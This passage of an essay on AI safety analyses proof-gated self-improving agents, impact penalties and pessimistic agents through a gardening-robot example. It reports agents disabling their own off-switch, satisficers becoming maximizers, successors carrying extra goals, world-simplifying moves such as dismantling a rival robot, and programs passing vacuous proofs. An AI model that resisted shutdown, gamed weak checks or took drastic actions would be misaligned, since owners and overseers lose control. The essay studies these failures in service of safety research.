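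All of this work concerns an agent's trust in its own reasoning or its successor's. Even if the problem of trust were completely solved, the gardening agent still could not prove within 1,000 lines that the ladybirds will stay.

### Gödel machines that test instead

The people who have built self-improving systems dropped proofs mainly because proving most changes beneficial is "impossible in practice", as Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, rather than because of Löb's theorem. Their example is a coding agent that gains a new tool for running tests. A tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another, and the effect depends on how the language model inside the agent was trained. Nobody knows how to derive that effect from axioms.

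Over 80 rounds of modification, the Darwin Gödel Machine's score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. A version that required a proof before making each change, and never found one, would have stayed at 20%. Zhang and colleagues didn't build such a version, so the experiment shows how much unproved changes improved the score but doesn't show how many of those changes a good proof searcher could have justified.

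Two of the best agent's ancestors also scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both, even if their scores had been known exactly. Schmidhuber's original design counts future benefits, so it could in principle have accepted them, but only with a proof that the benefits would come.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, present a successor to this system in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. They replace proof because searching for it can be intractable. They found that an agent's own test score poorly predicts how good its later versions will be, so they judge an agent by the pooled results of the agent and all its descendants. On SWE-bench Verified, their system reached higher accuracy than the Darwin machine with less than half the processor time. They also prove that a perfect measure of a lineage's promise would be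 enough to reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions if proofs used no resources, only the final agent's performance mattered, and every test were repeatable.

The last condition is a major restriction. A coding agent can fail a thousand practice problems in a sandbox without hurting anybody, but an agent facing an asteroid gets one attempt. The success of these machines is good evidence that proof requirements are wasteful when failed trials do little harm, but much weaker evidence that they are wasteful for actions nobody can rehearse.

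Later work has continued to rely on testing. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin machine so that it can also modify its procedure for making modifications, and the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) treats the Darwin and Huxley machines as a representative line of research.

Tests can also lead an agent away from the best action. Moser and colleagues construct an example with ten tasks. An agent can do all ten, but too slowly for the benchmark's time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes it fast at one task and unable to do another. After five updates it scores 5, and a gate that relies on the benchmark has approved every step, but the agent can now do only five tasks. A sound proof checker would have blocked all five updates if its target theorem concerned the number of tasks the agent can actually do. An occasional test with a longer time limit would take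 less effort than a proof and would reveal the loss, though perhaps only after the gate had approved some of the updates.

### What a proof about the world is worth

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. An agent can prove a theorem of arithmetic without observing anything, but a proof about its environment needs premises about how likely various environments are. Observations can't supply all of these premises, since the agent needs some prior assumptions to draw conclusions from observations. It also has to assume that its memory is reliable. Hibbard therefore calls logical certainty "an illusion". In his view, requiring such proofs would make an agent too inefficient to behave intelligently.

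If Hibbard is right, the gardening agent gives up 0.30 for an assurance that is only as reliable as its assumptions about rain. That is a serious objection to treating a valid proof as certainty about the world. But even when the assumptions are doubtful, checking the proof keeps the agent from accepting a suggester's false claim about what follows from them. Hibbard's comparison holds when the statistical calculation is trustworthy, and people propose verifiers because they don't trust the component that does the calculating.

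Hibbard also thinks that agents can avoid the Löbian obstacle. The universe can hold only a finite amount of information, so an agent's goals and actions need only a logic of finite sets, in which Gödel's argument doesn't seem to work. But he concedes that a real agent may lack the time and memory to find many of the proofs that such a logic allows. The gardening agent would again be limited by its proof budget. Hibbard proposes estimating the probability that a system will depart from its design, and making that probability as small as possible, instead of relying on proof.

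### Narrowing the requirement

Schmidhuber answers worries about unprovable improvements by arguing in *Goedel Machines* that "humans cannot do much either" if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists. This is fair if it means that humans can't prove the rewrite useful, but humans adopt unproved improvements all the time, and so does the Darwin machine.

A more practical reply is that only irreversible acts need proofs. The agent could try anything it can undo based on the suggester's estimate, watch what happens, and save its limited resources for finding proofs for the rest. This would recover much of the loss where mistakes do little harm, while keeping the protection elsewhere.

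It is hard to decide which acts belong on the list. Whether an act is reversible is itself a claim about the world, and the agent can't just take an untrusted suggester's word for it. The rule would also be of limited use in the garden. The agent could water on a hunch, but it couldn't get the ladybirds back, and a visitor who trips over a spade may stay injured. Waiting for a proof can also be irreversible, as it would be with the asteroid on its way.

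Self-modification would usually still need a proof also, because a successor might prevent anyone from restoring the old version. Yet the Löbian obstacle makes self-modification the hardest kind of action to justify.

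## The view that an easily proved action may still be a drastic one

A proof requirement can fail by rejecting good actions, or by accepting an action that does what its proof establishes but also changes a great deal that the proof leaves out. Paving the garden is an example, because the proof doesn't account for the loss of 95% of the garden.

An action with a short proof can still be hard to predict, and even a predictable action can have a large impact. This would seldom matter if most actions with short proofs were small and unsurprising.

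### Provable, predictable and low-impact actions

Suppose a neighbour offers the gardening agent a bet on a fair die. On five of the faces, the neighbour will nurse every plant back to health. On the sixth, the neighbour will bulldoze the garden. Accepting has an expected utility of 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 0, or about 0.83, against 0.50 for doing nothing. If the agent's axioms include the terms of the bet, a few lines of arithmetic prove that accepting is better than the default, as with the die ticket, even though nobody can tell beforehand whether the garden will survive. A suggester that offers the best provable action would also prefer this bet to paving, which is worth 0.60. A utility function that gave extra weight to losing everything could change the answer, but the proof would still be about an average over the possible outcomes.

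Paving, by contrast, is both predictable and drastic, because it removes the things that make a garden hard to reason about. It is an *environment-simplifying* action, meaning one that makes the surroundings easier to reason about, for example by removing moving objects or other agents.

Releasing ladybirds alters only 1% of the garden, but proving that enough of them will stay takes 8,000 lines. Some actions are also predictable without being provable. A gardener with thirty years' experience may be nearly certain that the roses will flower in June if someone prunes them now, but the agent can use that knowledge only if it follows from the axioms.

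A short proof therefore shows only that an action is easy to reason about. That can be because the action involves little of the garden, as watering does, or because it destroys most of the garden, as paving does.

### What a proof of a goal leaves out

A proof that an action achieves a goal G does not establish "G and nothing else", as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff remark in their 2013 draft. If watering the beds achieves G, then so does watering the beds and burning down the neighbour's shed, provided the fire doesn't reach the plants. To prove this, the suggester has to add some lines showing that the fire won't reach the plants, but it doesn't have to address the harm to the neighbour.

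Software offers the closest working comparison, because language models already write programs together with proofs for a checker. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models formal specifications and asked for both a program and a proof. Between attempts, a model could change its program to make the proof easier. When the researchers inspected some of the specifications by hand, they found a few that trivial programs could satisfy. As a hypothetical example, a specification for sorting a list and removing duplicates might require only that the result be in order and contain no repeats. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list has nothing out of order and nothing repeated.

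Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Verified but Vacuous* of a program that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification requires only that the result be at least zero, so a program that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7. They also reproduced an existing pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on simple coding tasks. On one benchmark, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 1.9% of those accepted had a stated requirement that referred to a separate specification.

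The gap between those figures is easy to misread. About 95% of the accepted programs stated no requirement on their results, because the examples in the pipeline's prompt didn't include one. A requirement written directly into a program can also be meaningful. The researchers' own pipeline, which requires the link to a specification, gives a better measure of the problem. On two benchmarks, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

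These failures are mild, since a program that returns 0 doesn't affect the rest of the computer. They show that passing a proof check guarantees only what the theorem covers, but they aren't evidence that the easiest way to satisfy a weak theorem tends to be destructive.

A more detailed theorem can be wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct. One routine, for the cryptographic scheme FrodoKEM, always packed two bits into each coefficient, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. Every proof passed, and the developers found the mistake only when they ran the larger versions on inputs with known answers.

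Side effects are especially hard to put into a theorem because nobody can list them all beforehand. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) studies AI agents that operate ordinary software, and does not rely on proofs. It gives the example of an agent that adds unrequested items to a shopping cart. Success criteria written before a task can't list every way it might go wrong, so the paper's verifier design includes a separate review of what the agent did. A proof-gated agent can't wait for such a review because it must finish its proof before it acts.

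### Extra goals in a successor

The same gap matters more when the action is to build a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the extra goals that a successor may have besides its parent's goal, G, "barnacles". If the parent needs proof only that the successor will achieve G, it can approve one that achieves G and also collects garden gnomes. That successor may in turn build one that collects gnomes and birdbaths.

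An expected-utility inequality limits these extra goals but does not exclude them. Suppose a successor devoted entirely to the garden would be worth 0.70, while the default is worth 0.50. A successor that spends most of its time on gnomes and brings the garden to 0.52 is still better than the default, so the proof is valid even though the builders get 0.18 less than they would from the fully devoted successor.

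Soares sets a stricter condition, under which the parent must prove that the successor will only ever take its default action or an action with a proof that it is at least as good by the parent's utility function. An interest in gnomes could then survive only in the successor's suggester, where it could influence the choice among actions that have such a proof. The suggester could still propose paving the garden if the digging happened to uncover a few gnomes.

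A successor can also be drastic because it pursues the right goal too hard. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that the easiest way for a satisficing agent to reach its threshold may be to rewrite itself as a maximizer, which by definition does at least as well by the same utility function. The rewrite is easier if it is simple and the plan that would otherwise reach the threshold is complicated.

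A reader of the post gave an example. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips. She is about to play a game in which a coin toss gives her either 8 paperclips or a choice of prizes. If she gets the choice, the host offers her 9 paperclips and, if she refuses, 10. As a satisficer she would have to take the 9, so her expectation before the toss is 8.5, which is too low. If she were a maximizer, she would hold out for the 10, which would raise her expectation to exactly 9. She therefore has a reason to become a maximizer before the coin lands.

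Other readers objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. They also pointed out that much depends on how "satisficer" is defined, since an agent whose utility stops rising at 9 paperclips would be indifferent between the two prizes.

It takes one line to prove that a perfect maximizer does at least as well as anything else, but a proof-gated agent's suggester would also have to prove that some particular program is a maximizer, or close enough to one. In a complicated world that proof is likely to be extremely long, if it exists at all. Another reader describes a version of the danger that seems more realistic, in which the agent builds a machine that gathers resources until it reaches the target and then carries on without supervision. A proof that the agent will reach its target need not cover what the machine does afterwards.

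### Two reasons to simplify the world

The examples so far show only that drastic actions can pass. The formulas in the 2014 work suggest that actions which simplify the environment may sometimes pass more easily than gentler ones. Fallenstein and Soares do not draw this conclusion, and the two arguments for it below are inferences from their formulas. Experiments on agents that prefer predictable surroundings are better evidence of how often such behaviour occurs.

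One inference comes from how a parent values its successor. Suppose the parent knows only that the successor is also proof-gated, and that it can trust the successor's proofs. Whatever the successor observes, it will then do at least as well as its own default. Fallenstein and Soares combine this with a condition on the two defaults:

P′(∗) · EU′∗ + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, π′_fb(o′)) ≥ EU(o, π_fb(o))

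Here o′ is a possible observation by the successor, P′(o′) is its probability, and π′_fb is the successor's fallback policy. EU′ is expected utility once the parent has acted. The first term covers the chance that the successor will no longer observe and act in the normal way, and EU′∗ is the value in that case. The right-hand side is the value of the parent's default now. The successor's suggester does not appear in the inequality, so however good it is, it adds nothing to what the parent can prove by this route.

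Suppose that in spring the gardening agent considers clearing the old beds and letting its successor decide what to plant after seeing the weather. If the successor plants well, the garden will reach 0.90. If it does nothing, the beds will stay bare and the garden will end at 0.20. The agent can credit this plan with only 0.20, which is below 0.50, so it can't approve the plan. It can approve paving the garden, because a paved garden is worth 0.60 even if the successor does nothing.

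An agent in this position will find it easier to approve futures in which its default does well. If the default is "do nothing", little remains to be done in those futures. Many of them are harmless. Mending a leaking roof, for example, leaves a house that needs less attention. The agent may also be able to improve the default instead of changing the world. If it gives the successor the fallback policy "plant beans in any bare bed", and proves that this would bring the cleared garden to 0.65, it can approve clearing the beds. Designers who fix the default permanently at "do nothing" because it seems safest would prevent the agent from taking the gentler option of improving the default.

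The other inference comes from Soares's requirement that the parent control the place where its successor will run, such as a robot's processor. In the strict version, the parent must prove that the processor will run the intended program with probability 1. Soares thinks this unrealistic in most environments. Cosmic rays or an unexpected failure could interfere, and so could other agents trying to control the same place. The relaxed version allows for failure. In simpler symbols, it is:

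q · F + (1 − q) · D′ ≥ D

Here q is the probability that the processor won't act as the intended program would, and F is the expected utility in that case. D′ is the value of the successor's default if the installation works, and D is the value of the parent's default now. When F is less than D′, the inequality becomes:

q ≤ (D′ − D) ÷ (D′ − F)

If the parent's default (D) is worth 0.50, the successor's default (D′) is worth 0.60 and a failed installation (F) is worth 0.10, the agent can tolerate a failure probability of up to 20%. If D′ is only 0.51, the limit falls to about 2.4%. The limit is zero if D′ is no higher than D and F is lower than both.

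The garden might also contain a second robot that sometimes takes over other machines' processors. The gardening agent must then prove an upper limit on the chance that this robot will interfere, which means reasoning about the robot's program, which may be long and obscure. Proving that a dismantled robot won't interfere takes much less work. A plan to dismantle the robot and then install the successor might therefore fit within the proof budget when installing the successor alone would not, even if the robot was never likely to interfere.

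The agent could also lock the processor in a steel cupboard, which might satisfy the inequality just as well. Interference is not always hard to rule out. Soares argues that in the simulated world Botworld, a robot that knows the rules well enough could prove that even the strict condition holds for its own next state or for a robot it builds.

### Where the inferences could fail

Soares presents his conditions as sufficient for approving a successor, so a parent could use other proofs. It might work out what its successor would plant in each kind of weather, and then credit the plan with the full 0.90. That becomes harder as the successor becomes more capable. Demski and colleagues adopt Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Vingean principle* that a theory of trust must allow for a successor whose choices its parent can't predict. With such a successor, the parent may have little to rely on except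 the successor's default. It would then be most inclined to simplify the world when its successor could best handle a complicated one.

The agents that Demski and colleagues study don't need proofs, so they avoid this problem. But the model assumes that a self-modification is certain to work, so it isn't evidence about the temptation to remove a rival robot.

A designer can also make the utility function count what paving destroys. Suppose the garden's owners give plant health a weight of 0.7 and the share of the garden left unaltered a weight of 0.3. Doing nothing now scores 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65. Paving scores 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.435, so a sound theory can't prove it at least as good as the default. Watering, at 0.67, and the ladybirds, at about 0.79, are still acceptable.

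This works because the owners thought to list unaltered ground. One reader of Armstrong's post argued that such a list needn't be complete. The more things an agent must look after, the more likely it is that anything missing from the list is connected to something on it. An agent that must keep a garden pleasant for bees, children and people who like to sit in the shade will struggle to justify paving it, even if worms aren't on the list. The argument is weaker for the rival robot, since dismantling it might not affect anything on the list.

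The effect can also reverse if the target theorem requires proof that the action does no harm. The suggester must then account for everything the action touches. Paving touches 95% of the garden, including tree roots and perhaps the neighbour's drains, while watering touches 5%. Computer scientists have made this relationship precise for computer memory. *A Semantic Basis for Local Reasoning* (Yang and O'Hearn, 2002) analyses a method in which a proof can concentrate on the memory cells that a program accesses. It proves the soundness of a rule for automatically inferring what stays the same in the rest of memory. With a method like this, a program that touches ten cells needs a proof about only those cells, however large the memory is.

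A garden is harder to divide into independent parts. The ladybirds alter 1% of it, but they can fly over the fence and eat the aphids next door. Having to prove a theorem about harm can also favor actions that simplify the situation. If the suggester must prove that no visitor will be hurt while the agent is replanting, the proof may be much easier if the agent locks the gate first.

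## Whether the caution comes from the proof or from what must be proved

An agent that must prove a theorem about an action's benefits may be able to justify paving a garden. If the theorem is about harm instead, paving can be harder to justify than watering. The agent must supply a proof in both cases, so the proof requirement alone can't explain the difference. One way to find out how much caution the requirement explains is to keep it fixed and change the default action and the theorem the agent must prove.

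### When a failed proof leads to action

Recall the agent that wants a button pressed, sooner or later, but never presses it because it trusts its own future reasoning. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*. Their formal version has one observation, ô, and two actions, 1 for pressing and 0 for waiting. Waiting leaves the agent with exactly the same choice at the next step:

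EU(ô, 1) = 1

EU(ô, 0) = EU(ô, the agent's own choice at the next step)

The default is to press. To justify waiting, the suggester must therefore prove that EU(ô, 0) ≥ 1. If the theory T includes an axiom under which anything T proves is true, the proof is easy:

1. At the next step, the agent will either press the button or take an action that T proves to be at least as good as pressing.
2. Anything T proves is true, so that action really is at least as good as pressing, which is worth 1.
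3. The agent's next choice is therefore worth at least 1, whichever it turns out to be.
4. Waiting is worth exactly as much as the next choice, so EU(ô, 0) ≥ 1.

The same proof works at every later step. The definition of EU doesn't expose the mistake, because if the agent always waits, the second equation only sets the value of waiting equal to itself.

With ZFC, the second step fails, and the failed proof makes the agent press the button. The model doesn't require the button to be harmless. If the button launched a missile and pressing it were the default, the agent would launch the missile whenever the suggester failed to prove that waiting was at least as good.

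Suppose the default is to wait. The agent then needs a proof to press the button, but the proof takes one line because expected utility never exceeds 1. An agent with a working suggester presses the button. If the suggester fails, the agent waits, whereas the original agent would have pressed. A proof requirement therefore biases an agent toward its default, which makes the agent passive only if its designers chose a passive default.

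Some defaults are almost impossible to leave. Fallenstein and Soares point out that if a Gödel machine's theory were inconsistent, the machine's future self might happen to approve the best possible action. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any action is strictly better than staying as it is.

The procrastination paradox can arise even without proofs. Fallenstein and Soares report that it occurs in almost the same form in a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities instead. The agent procrastinates because it trusts its successor's reasoning too much, and that trust doesn't require a formal proof.

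### A better default for the garden

So far, the garden's default has been to do nothing, which is worth 0.50. Suppose the owners replace that default with the gardeners' weekly routine of watering, weeding and pruning, which is worth 0.70, and keep the proof budget at 1,000 lines.

The new default, the routine, is worth 0.70. Watering the dry beds is worth 0.55 and paving 0.60, so a sound theory can't prove that either is at least as good as the routine, whatever the proof budget. Releasing ladybirds ties with the routine and would pass, but the proof takes about 8,000 lines. Replanting is better than the routine, but its proof takes about 40,000. Both proofs exceed the budget, so the provable set is empty and the agent follows the routine. Its loss compared with replanting falls from 0.30 to 0.20, and it no longer paves the garden.

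This agent does more good and less damage than the original one, but it isn't passive. It works in the garden every week and now needs a proof to stop. Suppose a late frost makes pruning harmful. Leaving the roses alone is better than the routine that week, but if the suggester can't prove this within 1,000 lines, the agent prunes them anyway. The owners could add "don't prune in a frost" to the routine, but they would have to think of it beforehand.

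### The same budget with different theorems

The theorem to be proved matters as much as the default. In the table below, the proof budget is always 1,000 lines, and the suggester offers the provable action it expects to be best. Suppose that a proof about an action's benefits takes about as long as before and the suggester's estimates are correct.

| Default | What the suggester must prove | Actions that pass | What the agent does |
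|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | At least as good as the default | Watering, paving | Paves |
| Weekly routine | At least as good as the default | None | Follows the routine |
| Do nothing | Expected utility of at least 0.58 | Paving | Paves |
| Do nothing | The plan uses no pesticide | All four | Replants |
| Do nothing | At least as good as the default, and alters at most 10% of the garden | Watering | Waters |

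One advantage of a fixed threshold over a comparison with the default is that it doesn't fall when the default is terrible. If an asteroid is coming and the threshold is a million lives saved, a shelter for 1,000 people won't pass. But a higher threshold doesn't necessarily make the agent's actions gentler. In the garden example, a threshold of 0.58 excludes watering and leaves paving as the only provable action.

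A threshold also lets an agent mix a good plan with a bad one. Suppose utility has no upper limit, the threshold is 10¹⁵, and the suggester has found a plan worth 2·10¹⁵. Tossing a coin to decide between this plan and a worthless one has an expected utility of exactly 10¹⁵, so the coin toss passes. So does a gamble with a 90% chance of the good plan and a 10% chance of a disaster worth −8·10¹⁵, since 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1. A better plan would let the agent risk a worse disaster. A comparison with the default has the same weakness. If the default were worth 0, the gamble would pass even with a disaster worth −18·10¹⁵.

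Requiring a proof of safety alone can make the agent bolder. The suggester can prove that a plan uses no pesticide by listing its steps, so even replanting has a short proof, however unpredictable the visitors are. The agent then reaches 0.90, the best result in the table. But the same requirement would also allow a plan to dig up every plant, since that uses no pesticide either. The agent replants only because the suggester happens to offer a good plan, and it no longer has a guarantee of doing at least as well as its default.

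The cap on change produces the behaviour that people often expect from the proof requirement itself. The cap rules out paving, which alters 95% of the garden. Releasing the ladybirds would stay within the cap, but proving that they do any good takes too long. The agent therefore waters the dry beds and gives up the extra 0.05 from paving. With a budget of 8,000 lines, it could release the ladybirds. It could not replant with any budget, because replanting alters 40% of the garden, so the agent loses at least 0.20 under the cap however good the suggester becomes.

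### An interpreter that protects old results

In a working program, too, the caution depends on what must be proved. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and lets those programs change its rules. Anyone, including a language model, may propose a change, but must include a proof that the proof checker Lean accepts. The proof must show that the new interpreter is a *conservative extension* of the old one, which means roughly that programs that already worked still give the same results.

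In this language, (+ 1 2) means "add 1 and 2". The expression (2 3 4) has no meaning at first, because 2 isn't an operation. One proposal makes a number in the first position mean multiplication, so (2 3 4) gives 24. The interpreter accepts this change, since (+ 1 2) still gives 3. Another proposal would double every numeric result. The interpreter rejects it because (+ 1 2) would give 6, so nobody can prove that old results stay the same.

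Doubling every result is at least as simple and predictable as the multiplication rule, so neither trait explains why the interpreter rejects it. The interpreter rejects doubling because the theorem requires existing results to stay the same. The same theorem should also block useful repairs. If the original interpreter had a fault that made (+ 1 2) give 4, correcting it would change an existing result. The theorem also doesn't require a new rule to be useful. A rule that made (2 3 4) give 0 would still leave the results of old programs unchanged.

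Amin treats the kind of evidence a gate requires and the policy it enforces as separate design choices. A gate could require proofs but enforce a different policy, or enforce a cautious policy using weaker evidence. In the interpreter, even the policy can change, but only through another gate one level up.

The interpreter is a much easier setting for proof than a garden. Its rules are entirely formal, so a proof can cover every program someone might run on it.

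### Penalising impact without a proof

Designers can also ask for caution directly. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced *attainable utility preservation* for agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward. The designers may have specified the wrong reward, so the agent should avoid actions that would make it hard to pursue a corrected one later. The method gives the agent some auxiliary goals and penalises actions that change how well it could achieve them:

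Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) ÷ Scale(s)

Here s is the current state, a is an action, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted future reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible. R is the ordinary reward, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Scale(s) is the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅) over all auxiliary goals, and dividing by it makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards.

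Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. An ordinary agent pushed a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it, bumped into a person, and disabled its own off-switch. The full version of the method avoided all of these. It also rescued a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back, and didn't interfere with a moving pallet. The auxiliary goals were random, and five were enough in the crate world. The method seems to work because many goals depend on the same things. For instance, breaking a machine interferes with every goal that needs the machine.

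The penalty counts increases in ability as well as decreases. This matters for the off-switch because an agent that avoids shutdown becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. An agent penalised only for decreases disabled the switch.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later applied the method to four tasks in SafeLife, a much more complicated test suite based on Conway's Game of Life. Using a single random auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, and the method added modest overhead. None of these agents had to prove anything, so the experiments are good evidence that caution doesn't depend on proofs, though only in simulated worlds where a mistake does no real harm.

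Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider a far more powerful AI. They propose that it should maximize U = u − μR, where u is its ordinary goal, R measures its impact and μ sets the weight of the penalty. They want u to have an upper limit that is fairly easy to approach, so that a huge gain in u can't outweigh the penalty for a huge impact.

One way to measure impact is to compare the world with one in which the AI was never switched on. The signal that starts the AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI can then estimate how the future would probably differ if the signal had failed. One version of the impact measure, R, uses millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference that switching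 on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. An AI that took over the world would find it hard to leave all of them unchanged.

Armstrong and Levinstein use probabilities to measure impact because even a trivial act can have large consequences that nobody could foresee. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who has apricots instead of biscuits and then decides a close election. The breakfast changes the result but hardly changes anyone's forecast, so it counts as low impact.

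The garden example shows how an impact penalty differs from a proof requirement. Let R be the share of the garden altered, and let μ be 0.6. Replanting scores 0.90 − 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.66, and releasing the ladybirds scores 0.70 − 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.694. Watering scores 0.52, doing nothing 0.50 and paving 0.03. An agent that maximizes this score without needing a proof releases the ladybirds. If it also needs a proof of at most 1,000 lines that its action scores at least as well as doing nothing, it waters the dry beds.

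The penalty makes the agent reject paving in both cases. The proof requirement makes it give up the ladybirds, which do more good and alter less of the garden. In return, the owners don't have to trust the suggester's estimate of what the ladybirds will do. This is useful if the suggester might be mistaken or dishonest, but it doesn't lower the agent's impact.

A penalty on impact can also rule out a large change that everyone wants. Armstrong and Levinstein consider an asteroid that people could deflect with a laser. A single low-impact AI would not aim the laser, because saving the Earth is a very large impact. They suggest using two AIs, each of which computes one of the laser's two coordinates and evaluates its actions as if the other were switched off. The laser would then miss, so giving the correct coordinate would have little impact. Because both AIs are actually on, together they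 aim the laser correctly. This fails if the AIs can detect each other.

### Choosing a baseline and a weight

An impact penalty needs a *baseline*, the state of affairs with which it compares the agent's actions. Like the default in a proof-gated agent, the baseline can produce strange behaviour if designers choose it badly. Turner and colleagues compared three:

- **The starting state.** This penalises changes that would have happened anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands. In the experiments, an agent with this baseline stopped the moving pallet.
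- **The world as it would be if the agent had never acted.** The agent rescues the vase, collects its reward, and then puts the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken without it.
- **Doing nothing at the present step.** This removes the reason to put the vase back, and it is the baseline that the successful version used.

The third baseline has a fault too, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) explain in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent receives the whole penalty for the vase when it opens the door, so it has no further reason to close the door. Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back both undo an effect of the agent's earlier action, but people want the agent to do only the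 first.

One proposed remedy is to let the agent undo its effects but keep rewarding it for as long as the task stays done, so that it would leave the rescued vase alone. Lindner and colleagues reply that continuing rewards could lead the agent to ignore other side effects and give it a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest using a causal model to identify the consequences of completing the task, which the agent should leave in place, and letting it undo everything else. They know how to do this for tasks with a definite end, but not for tasks that go on indefinitely.

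A small impact can also be worse than a large one. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose AI is penalised for each kilogram of waste. The AI may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Changing the weight of the penalty doesn't help, because with a heavy penalty the plant closes, and with a light one the AI still prefers the toxic reaction. The designers therefore have to specify which effects are bad, which a general measure of impact was supposed to make unnecessary.

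In a chaotic world, almost any action makes the future differ from the baseline in many details, so a strong penalty for such differences can stop the agent from doing anything. The problem gets worse as the agent predicts those details better. Comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein propose, would help with effects that nobody can foresee. Lindner and colleagues considered this promising in 2021 but knew of no working version.

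The weight of the penalty, λ, is also hard to set. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue the auxiliary goals. The penalty then equals the scale it is divided by, and the agent's net reward is 1 − λ. This is 0.33 at the researchers' usual setting of 0.67, but it is negative if λ is above 1, so the agent never finishes its task. They suggest that designers could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent becomes useful.

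Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe. The AI might do nothing through a million reductions in the weight, then behave dangerously after the next one. There may be no safe setting in between, because people would talk about anything the AI visibly did, and that talk could affect economic policy or the future of AI. In the garden example the safe range is wide, since the ladybirds score best for any μ between about 0.51 and 20. But that range depends on counting only altered ground as impact, and it could easily disappear if the measure also included the neighbours' gossip.

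*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, still called the problem open. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the weight automatically, raising it after failures and lowering it after successes. This keeps the long-run failure rate close to a chosen target but offers less protection if a single failure is irreversible.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a guard called POLAR that stops a language model from using a tool if the result would be hard to reverse. This rule is simpler than measuring a software agent's impact on the whole world, but someone still has to decide which actions count as reversible.

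### Pessimism about anything new

An agent can also be cautious because it considers that it might misunderstand the world. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that starts with many possible models of its environment and updates their probabilities as it learns. It selects models from the most probable down until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then rates each plan by its reward under the worst of these models for that plan, and prefers the plan with the highest rating. The agent can also defer to a *mentor*, who may be a human. It defers at random, with a higher probability when the mentor seems likely to do better, but it always defers if every plan has a worst-case rating of zero.

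The unstudied beetle from the earlier example might eat either the aphids or the plants. If it is likely to eat the plants under some plausible model, the pessimistic agent leaves it in its box. A proof-gated agent would do the same only if its designers had represented their ignorance in a way that blocked the proof.

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, as long as a computer can recognise E without exceeding certain limits on time and memory. Among the agent's models is one that matches the real world exactly until E happens, after which reward is zero forever. As long as E hasn't happened, no observation can count against this model relative to the true one. If the agent is pessimistic enough, the model stays in the set it considers. Every plan that would immediately cause E then has a worst-case rating of zero, so the agent chooses another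 plan or asks the mentor. If w is the initial probability of this gloomy model, then

P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) ÷ w

The designers don't have to define E or even think of it. If E is "everyone is probably about to die" and the mentor would never cause it, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't either. The result assumes that the true environment is one of the agent's models.

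The agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. It can also do better. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, and heads earns twice as much as tails. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

If the gloomy model starts with a probability of one in a million, setting β at 99% gives no guarantee, because 0.01 divided by 0.000001 is far more than 1. Keeping the risk below 1% requires a β above 99.999999%, and the agent must then consider very many unlikely models before it does anything new. Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor act for a long time first would improve the guarantee by raising the probability of the true model. It would also raise the probability of the gloomy model, but only in proportion.

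*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* argues that even a 99% pessimistic agent could often outperform people, because people very often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real. This is plausible, but an agent at 99% may not be pessimistic enough for the safety result to apply. In a forum post with the same title, Cohen writes that it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. He adds that the agent might never become much better than a human, and that no practical computer could run it.

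The safety result applies to good events as well as bad ones. If nobody has ever deflected an asteroid, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably leave the first attempt to its mentor. As a reader of the post remarked, extreme circumstances can't make such an agent take extreme action.

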